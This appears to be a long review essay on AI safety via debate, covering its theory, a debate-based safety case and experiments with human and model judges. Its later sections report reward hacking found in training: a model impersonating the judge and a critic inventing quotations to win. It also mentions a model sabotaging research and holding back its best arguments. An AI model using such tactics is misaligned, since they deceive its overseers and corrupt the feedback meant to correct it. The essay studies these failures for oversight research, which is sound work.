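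Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. For a proof with 30 steps that must all be true, ρ is 30, and a 1% chance of being wrong at each step could add up to a 30% chance that the proof fails.

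Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With *d* levels of subclaims, developers may need to run about ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims at each level, and the protocol is roughly as slow as challenging steps at random. Brown-Cohen's team suggests that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs that software can check, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

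When an argument isn't stable enough, Alice loses even if she is right. The protocol may therefore reject good answers, but this shouldn't make it accept more bad ones. Its guarantee holds on average across many questions, so a judge can still be misled on a particular one.

The results are also purely theoretical. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but its procedure for constructing Bob requires the true answers, so nobody could use it to train a real model. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

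### A safety case that depends on its judges

Even a sound protocol would be only part of the evidence that a model is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Theirs is about a slightly superhuman model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. It makes four claims:

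- Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
- A model that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
- The model remains mostly correct while in use, because the debates and the training continue.
- The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The second claim depends on the judges. Buhl's team imagines a procedure, far too large to run, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every branch. Debate is meant to reach the same result with much less work. If the judges' mistakes make that procedure reach a wrong conclusion, a perfect debate will reach it too. In practice, a model that imitates human judges would give the verdicts, so a developer would have to show both that its verdicts closely match those of real people and that those people's verdicts are close to the truth.

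Developers could run trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones, but people who judge those well might do worse on other questions. Without an answer key, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how much error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest things to secure. They also don't know how to make sure that the models don't hold back their best arguments during training. They say the overall case isn't strong with current techniques.

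*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of work, including the definition Buhl and colleagues use, for borrowing the term "safety case" from safety-critical industries without following their practice. Safety cases in those industries cover possible harms throughout a system's life, which alignment safety cases rarely consider enough, according to the paper.

### Mistakes that judges share

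Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic errors by judges but not random ones, which they expect to average out over training. In the prime debate, if the judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 2% of checks, a lie succeeds in about 2% of debates, and honesty is still the better strategy. But if the judge always takes 51 for a prime and is right about the other 63 numbers, Alice can win every debate by placing her lie at 51, and training will reward her for doing so. This is judge hacking, and it can't be detected from the judge's average accuracy, which is still about 98%.

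Using more judges reduces random errors but not errors that all the judges share. If three judges each make independent mistakes 2% of the time, their majority will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if all three believe that 51 is prime, they will agree on the wrong answer. The same problem affects a safeguard in the safety case, which is to debate a finished research paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row once in 100,000 tries. But repeating the debate barely helps if the paper passes because of a mistake that all the judges make.

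Bob can respond that 51 is 3 × 17, and most judges would then change their minds. A judge's systematic error makes debate fail only if the honest debater can't correct it. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise.

A small experiment from 2018 shows how errors can become concentrated. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in a picture, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. The judge was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 89% when the debaters chose them. With random pixels, its errors were spread fairly widely across the digits, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules let the debaters reveal only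 pixels with ink on them, so the honest one couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The theorems about more realistic debaters don't remove the problem, because they use human judgment as the standard of correctness. The 2023 protocol can handle raters who disagree, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is reliably wrong about some questions. In the prover–estimator protocol, the human verdict settles the final bet, so any mistake people make consistently counts as the truth. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased, but this would require someone to identify those claims.

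Judges may not be able to avoid bias by reasoning more carefully. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that people who based their verdicts on physical or concrete evidence tended to judge debates more accurately, although the groups were small. But no kind of reasoning that participants described protected them from the biases the study tested.

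## Has debate helped human judges in experiments?

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show when lies are harder to defend than to refute. In the first two studies with human judges, published by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, people argued for competing answers to hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test. Each side had one turn in the first study and two in the second, and the arguments did not help judges answer the questions in either study. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe these as "short debates without full information access". Judges in later experiments read longer exchanges, and debate usually helped them, though some judges still did little better than guessing.

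### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate helped judges. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns arguing and judging. Arguers could quote from a story the judges couldn't see. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

Debates also took fewer rounds than consultancies (2.7 on average, against 4) and revealed less of the story (3.5%, against 5.8%). Consultants quoted more than debaters did, and the team suspects they had to because judges had no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if an opponent who has read the story can't refute it.

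Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld a key piece of evidence that the judge never managed to extract. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. When judges got debates wrong, in 46% of cases the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. These breakdowns cover only about 25 mistakes in each format, and one mistake could have several causes.

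The team began collecting debates in February but didn't introduce consultancy until June. The mix of participants changed over those months, so any difference between the results of debate and consultancy could partly reflect who took part.

With GPT-4 as the arguer, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much text per round as people did, often repeated quotations, and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

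Michael's team expects that as arguers become more skilled, judges will become more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. Their results fit this pattern. When humans replaced GPT-4 as the arguers, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% with debate and fell from 80% to 74% with consultancy. But neither difference was significant, so the prediction was still unconfirmed in 2023.

A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* provided some support for the first half of it. The researchers had a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

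In one version of this experiment, judges only read a finished transcript. In another, they could question the debaters after every round. Accuracy was the same in both versions, which surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Judges' confidence did help predict whether they were right. In the transcript-only version, they were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Michael's judges were less reliable when they were very confident, and the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

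Judges again reached wrong verdicts most often because the model arguing the honest side made a weak case, usually by choosing its quotations badly. More capable debaters should choose better quotations, but they should also be better at defending wrong answers, so the net effect is hard to predict.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Nobody has a view about an invented story they haven't read, but many judges will already have opinions about a public controversy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants marked a factual claim about the disease as true or false, read three rounds of argument by GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions, and then answered again. GPT-4o had reference sources to cite. (The team also tried claims about climate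 change, but only with model judges.)

Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy barely changed it (61% before, 60% after). The improvement of 15.2 percentage points that the paper's abstract gives for people with mainstream beliefs is the difference between their final scores with debate and with consultancy. Debate itself raised their accuracy by about 7 points, and consultancy lowered it by about 7. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the 4.7-point difference between their final scores with the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

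Consultancy did so badly because GPT-4o moved judges about as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones. In the published counts, the share of judges who agreed with the consultant rose from 62% to 84% when it defended the right answer, and from 39% to 63% when it defended the wrong one. The final false positive rate of 63% is close to what Si's and Recchia's teams found with other models and questions.

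The experiment was a weaker test of prejudice than it sounds, because people's general beliefs made little difference to their answers. Before reading any arguments, people with mainstream beliefs were right about 64% of the claims and sceptics about 61%. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, which someone who believes that masks work could judge either true or false.

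Participants were also overconfident after both methods. Their Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered "50%" to every claim would have scored 0.25.

### Unfamiliar technologies

Carro's team tested people who had no practice as judges and no quotations to rely on. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Each participant judged either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, or a consultancy with a single copy. The researchers kept responses from 507 people.

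Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and concluded such flights weren't viable. Participants then read three rounds of debate, with at most 100 words per turn, and chose again.

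The debaters had to stay consistent with the matching general statement, so one of them had to claim that supersonic passenger flight had never worked. This dishonest debater's opening said "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", which follows logically from a false premise. Its opponent brought up Concorde, but a reader who has never heard of Concorde has to decide which of two equally fluent models made up its facts.

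In the main result, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Members of two other groups also read a debate individually before discussing it, so until then they had done the same task as the main debate group.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
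| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussed with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The main debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. This was probably chance, since a group of 92 guessers would miss 50% by at least that much about one time in eight, and the other groups started close to 50%. But a low start makes a gain look larger, because more people have a wrong answer to correct, so the rates at which people switched answers are a fairer measure. In the main debate group, 35% of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 11% of those who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. At those rates, a group that started at 50% would have reached about 62%, a gain of 12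 points instead of 16.

Accuracy across the three groups that read a debate rose from 48% to 59%. This gain is a more believable estimate of the benefit than the headline figure, and it is unlikely to be chance, since 58 people switched to the right answer and only 25 to the wrong one. But 59% is still a poor score on a two-option question. About two-thirds of the people who started with a wrong answer kept it after reading a strong model's case for the right one.

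Some of these people may have had reasonable grounds. The researchers wrote the statements from sources they considered reliable, and no specialists checked them. One of the general statements counted as true was that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on how "organ" is defined.

### Was debate better than consultancy?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, because accuracy rose significantly in the debate group but not in the consultancy group. This doesn't establish that the two methods differ, since similar results can fall on either side of the significance threshold. The paper's main results include a direct test between two versions of debate, but none between debate and consultancy.

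In a rough test using the counts in the table, chance could easily explain the difference between the final scores of 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy (p is about 0.24). The changes in accuracy, a rise of 16.3 points for debate and a fall of 2.5 for consultancy, differ more clearly (p is about 0.03), but that p-value isn't adjusted for the many other comparisons in the study, and it depends on the debate group's low starting accuracy. The groups also took part in separate studies with different average pay, about £17 an hour for the main debate group and £11.50 for consultancy. The evidence leans towards debate but isn't conclusive.

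Debate and consultancy differed most clearly in their effect on confidence. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% but did not improve their accuracy. Debate raised confidence less, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose.

The team also tested whether people learned something general from a debate. Another 89 participants read one debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. After the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for instance, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They got 58.4% right, almost the same as the main group, and the team takes this as a sign that the benefit carries over. However, the score isn't significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to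 13 in the other.

### Votes and discussions

Carro's team tested whether several judges together would do better than one judge, who was right 59% of the time. They sorted 216 existing participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for people in the study. Weighted voting was right in only two more of the 72 groups than simple voting.

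Majority voting makes the debate's effect look bigger than it was for individual judges. A majority vote moves accuracy further from 50%, lowering it for judges who start slightly below that level and raising it for those who start slightly above. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 63% of the time, which is very close to the observed result. Under the same assumption, reaching 90% would take about 50 judges per claim.

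In practice, group members' mistakes won't be independent. When most members of a group believed the false general statement, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time after the debate, or 44% with weighted votes.

Confidence is a more promising way to decide which verdicts to trust. In a combined sample of people who had read debates, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75% and left little more than a quarter of the verdicts.

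Discussion among participants didn't improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes in online chat rooms moderated by a researcher. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Other participants each joined a chat with two models that defended opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance, and their confidence rose from 71% to 76%.

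### Models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also used eight models as judges. Five were commercial models, which answered between 84% and 93% of the questions correctly before reading any arguments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85% to 79% after debate, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and fell by a similar amount after consultancy. The changes in the other three models' scores were small enough to be due to chance.

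Debate lowered the scores of all three small, openly available models, but only Gemma-3-4B's decline, from 72% to 48%, was significant. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second, so its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

Since the commercial models mostly began with the right answer, there was little for debate to correct. The team therefore instructed some of them to hold a false general belief but revise it if the arguments were good enough. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% after the debate, while GPT-5.2 dropped from 17% to 6%. These results are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model that sticks to a false belief may be unpersuaded or may just be playing the part it was given.

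Panels of models behaved somewhat differently from groups of people. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy dropped from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give in. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges with a mix of models and made-up personal backgrounds, but it didn't help panels of seven identical copies. The mixed panels differed from the identical ones in both models and backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

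### Why the results differ

Across the experiments with human judges, final accuracy with debate ranges from 58% to 88%.

| Experiment | Who argued | What the judge could see | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations from a hidden story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations from a hidden story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
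| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Arguments that cite sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments only | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

The most capable debaters produced the lowest scores, so general ability can't be the main explanation. Evidence that the judge can trust is a more likely explanation. In the story experiments, a debater could interpret the text misleadingly but could not invent a quotation without the judge noticing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* warns that without this safeguard, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer is correct. The debater who denied that supersonic airliners had ever worked did much the same thing.

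Carro and colleagues suggest that debate is better at supplying missing information than at changing minds. A few quotations can teach people what they need to know about an unfamiliar story, but people with a mistaken belief have to give it up. Their human results fit this only partly, because people who began with a false general belief improved more (from 20% to 44% in the main debate group), though they also had more room to improve.

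The judges' experience also varied. Michael's judges learned the right answer after every debate, and many were competitive debaters. The 2024 study trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. Carro's participants were members of the public who judged one debate each. Even among Michael's judges, accuracy varied, and each of the better half was right at least 90% of the time. No experiment varied practice while holding the use of verified quotations fixed, or the reverse, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap between 88% and 58%.

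Debaters' skill probably matters most when it is very low. GPT-4 in 2023 used its quotations so badly that judges did no better with two copies of it arguing than with one. In each of the other four comparisons, accuracy was 9 or 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy, whoever was arguing. But skill can also help the wrong side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, biased presentation shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Michael's team points out that dishonest debaters may have better tactics than anyone tried in these experiments. For example, none of the experiments was designed to test obfuscated arguments, in which even the honest side can't find the flaw.

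### What beating consultancy means

Consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy experiments can measure how much more often judges accept right answers than wrong ones. The larger this difference, the more a model trained on the judges' decisions is rewarded for being right. In Rahman's consultancies, judges accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a difference of 21 points. In the debates, they chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a difference of 40 points. On these figures, a model trained through debate would have about twice as much incentive to be right.

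Someone who only wants the correct answer can use open consultancy instead and ask a model what it thinks. If the adviser is right on a share *c* of the claims, and Rahman's judges treat its right and wrong answers as they did before, their accuracy will be:

accuracy = 0.84 × *c* + 0.37 × (1 − *c*)

This reaches debate's 70% when the adviser is right about 70% of the time, and exceeds it when the adviser is right more often. The calculation is rough, because people would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, and a model's own mistakes may be more or less convincing than falsehoods it is told to defend.

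In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-4o, the oldest of the commercial models they used as judges, chose the right statement 86% of the time without reading a debate. A participant who copied its answers would have done far better than the people who read debates between two copies of a stronger model (58%), and better than the confidence-weighted votes (65%). With the hidden stories, a judge could probably also have done better than 84% by asking one of the arguers for an honest opinion, because the arguers had read the stories and rarely disagreed with the official answer.

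That only works if the adviser is trying to be right. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody can be sure the adviser is trying to be right, or in which it is sincere but mistaken. We can learn little about either case from accuracy on questions the adviser already answers correctly. A more useful experiment would let a model choose its own answer, have a second copy argue against it, and count how many of the first model's mistakes people catch and how many of its right answers they reject. None of these experiments did that with human judges.

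## Do tests with model judges tell us about human judges?

Several experiments used a similar design, but with models as judges. Model judges are cheap and fast. Kenton and colleagues generated about five million model responses across nine tasks for their 2024 study, far more than any team could collect from people. A model judge also doesn't get tired or remember the last debate it read, so researchers can change one detail, run everything again and see what difference it made.

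Human judges are even less practical for training a model. If a small training run produced 10,000 solutions, a person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 1,700 hours, and the training would have to wait for every verdict.

Results from model judges apply to people if the same methods help both by roughly similar amounts, even if the model judges are less accurate than people. Results about training need a stronger assumption. A model rewarded for convincing one judge will find that judge's particular mistakes, so the experiment is a good guide to human judges only if people make the same mistakes.

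Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that developers may naturally come to use one generation of models to judge the next. Experiments with model judges would then test the arrangement developers actually use, rather than use the model as a stand-in for a human judge. People would still have to decide whether the older model was a good enough judge.

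### Debate or answering alone

In the 2024 study, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued and four models judged, none of them more capable than the arguer. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. But consultancy is a weak baseline, so comparing debate with the model judge answering alone is more informative.

When the arguers had a source that the model judge couldn't see, three of the four did better with debate than alone. All four did better still when they could read the source themselves. On text questions with no hidden source, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the results were mixed:

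| Model judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the arguers | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to make much use of a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro had as much knowledge as the arguers. Those rows suggest that debate has a small benefit or none. The team suspects that developers had trained these models mainly to answer questions, which would make them worse at judging debates.

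Debate looked more useful when the arguer chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, model judges were about as easily convinced by a wrong adviser as by a right one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more right ones. Si's human participants showed the same trade-off when they read explanations for both sides.

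### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used newer models and didn't make any of them defend an answer they thought was wrong. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution, and both then argue for their positions. A weaker model judge, which can see the problem and the solution, labels the solution right or wrong. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

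The team scored verdicts by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for always agreeing. It averages two F1 scores, one for spotting right solutions and one for spotting wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + false alarms + misses)

Ann and Ben, the imaginary judges from the first section, were both 75% accurate. Ann accepted everything, so her F1 is 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.43. Ben's scores are 0.84 and 0.47, an average of 0.65.

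Debate raised macro-F1 for three of the five model pairs. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the model judge worked something out for itself, first without a critic and then with one.

| Proposer and critic | Model judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Verdicts with independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
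| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the model judge was given simpler instructions, and the team considers this estimate more reliable. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points without making the model judges reject noticeably more correct solutions.

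Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the model judge is when it sees only the solution. The model judge must also check the critic's claims. For example, if the critic names an input that makes a program fail, the model judge can trace what the program does with it. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the model judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

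The team acknowledges that five pairs is a small sample. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable. If the conditions apply to people too, the second is probably harder to meet. A strong model will often know more than a lay judge, but a judge who can't read code can't check whether a program really fails on the critic's example.

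Letting the proposer and critic reply to each other made almost no difference in the successful pairs. The model judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time after reading only their opening statements. The 2024 study also found no benefit from extra rounds. These results fit poorly with the theory of debate, in which replies narrow a large disagreement to one checkable point. But nobody had trained these models to use replies well, and people may need the replies more. In Michael's experiment, human judges made a quarter of their mistakes in debates that they had ended after one round.

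A reader of the team's post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that its format was a "scaffolded grader" and that scalable oversight needs tests in which the arguers are adversaries. The team agreed that the format wasn't adversarial. That matters because a critic that can give its own assessment is easier to trust than one that must attack every solution to win. The team said it wanted to try zero-sum debates under training pressure.

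The same post mentions a more basic problem with several datasets, whose answer keys were often wrong. The team dropped three datasets for this reason, including APPS, which Wen's team had used for their programming experiment.

### A wider gap in ability

If model judges are to stand in for people who oversee far more capable systems, the size of the gap in ability between judge and debater matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured models' general ability with Elo ratings based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. Models of different strengths then argued and judged debates on 20 questions from each of four datasets.

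On three of the datasets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable arguers weren't better at persuading them. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good judge needn't be helpless against a persuasive model. On the fourth dataset, neither the judge's nor the arguer's general ability made much difference.

The team also fitted lines to these results to estimate how well a weak model could oversee one rated 400 points higher. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each model judges a slightly stronger one, and chose the number of steps that worked best. Even so, they estimated only a 51.7% chance of success in debate, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses at random. The estimate gets closer to 50% as the rating gap widens.

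The 51.7% comes from a simple model of how ability affects judging, not from debates across that whole range. None of the language models was newer than early 2025. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability, since people may vote for a reply because they like its style.

### Training debaters

These experiments used models without further training, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train them. Developers could also train the model judge. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a judge on questions with known answers while training the debaters against copies of themselves.

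A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain from training debaters. The arguer was a small model, Llama 3 8B, and the questions were about hidden stories. At each turn, the arguer wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the debate after each one, and the arguer learned to favour the speech that left the model judge more confident in the arguer's side.

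Without further training, the model judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Julian Michael, one of the researchers, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge in an earlier study had agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. The team therefore trained GPT-4 Turbo on people's verdicts from two earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

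The trained debaters won more often, and the model judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants also made them more convincing but didn't improve the judge's accuracy. Averaged over the stages of training, accuracy was 68% with consultancy, 75% when the judge read two independent consultants side by side, and 77% with debate. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore came from showing the judge a case for each answer, and at most 2 points came from the debaters' responses to each other.

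Training also led the debaters and consultants to argue differently. The fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the text they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

The team then showed the arguments to a different model judge, GPT-4o, which they hadn't trained. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests the consultants had learned to exploit one judge's quirks, while the debaters had learned something more general. The result gives only weak reason to hope that trained debaters would also be more helpful to people, because both judges were OpenAI models and probably had similar weaknesses.

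### Judge hacking during training

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash practised competition mathematics, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions. The experiment didn't rely on a hidden source. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) because a model judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF.

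In the baseline version, one player, Alice, writes a solution, and the model judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, criticises the solution before the judge decides. The same model learns both roles. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, as if someone had already approved her solution. About 90% of her solutions included such comments by the time training was 30% complete. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The model judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

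The team tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Ben would score 0.31. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate. Alice's accuracy also held up with debate, and she didn't develop the impersonation trick.

At its peak, accuracy on new problems was 72.63% in the baseline and 74.74% with debate. A third version rewarded Alice directly for matching the answer key and reached 77.30%, which serves as a rough ceiling. Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling that a method makes up:

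(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The percentage makes a two-point gain look large, and it is sensitive to small errors in the other scores. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, the same gain would count as 66%.

The comparison also uses the baseline at its peak, which developers could identify only with an answer key. Without one, they wouldn't know when to stop and might well end up with a model past that peak. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak.

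The model judge was not very weak, though, since it could solve about 67% of the new problems without help. Alice started slightly below that level. The team made the judge weaker by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Alice then exploited it faster, with or without Bob. Letting her reply to Bob's critique recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing her close to the level of debate with the normal model judge. Preliminary tests with the normal judge had shown no benefit from the reply.

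### Critics that win by bluffing

Bob earns reward by convincing the model judge, so he can exploit it too. In preliminary runs, his critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the model judge favoured long texts. The team now thinks judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

The researchers kept the game balanced by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but this may also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Bob's instructions mattered much less. One version told him to confirm correct solutions, but he still learned to attack almost all of them because he was rewarded only when Alice lost.

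Bob often bluffed with the weakened model judge, even within the word limit. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the question and put his claims in bold or capitals. Alice used similar tactics in her replies. Her accuracy still improved, presumably because a correct solution was easier to defend. But a person who read the critiques to decide whether a particular solution was right could be badly misled.

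An honest critic may also struggle to convince a judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the normal model judge to the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. He improved slowly, although he could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite accurately when that was his only task. The team suspects the model judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for him to learn from.

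Other attempts to prevent judge hacking did worse than the baseline. When the model judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, Alice learned to exploit it faster. Using critics that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than using none. All these results come from mathematics problems with a definite answer. The team expects model judges to be worse at telling good reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions.

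### Which mistakes do people and models share?

People and model judges have some of the same weaknesses. Flash Lite favored Bob's long critiques, and longer explanations made Steyvers's participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both also trust a lone adviser too much. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, close to the 74% or so for Rahman's human judges. Before the researchers trained it on human verdicts, GPT-4 Turbo was also overconfident, as were people in several of the earlier experiments.

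The evidence about emphatic wording is less clear. Bob also made false accusations when he wrote in capitals, so the capitals may not be what swayed the weakened model judge. The studies of human readers differ on how much an assertive tone matters.

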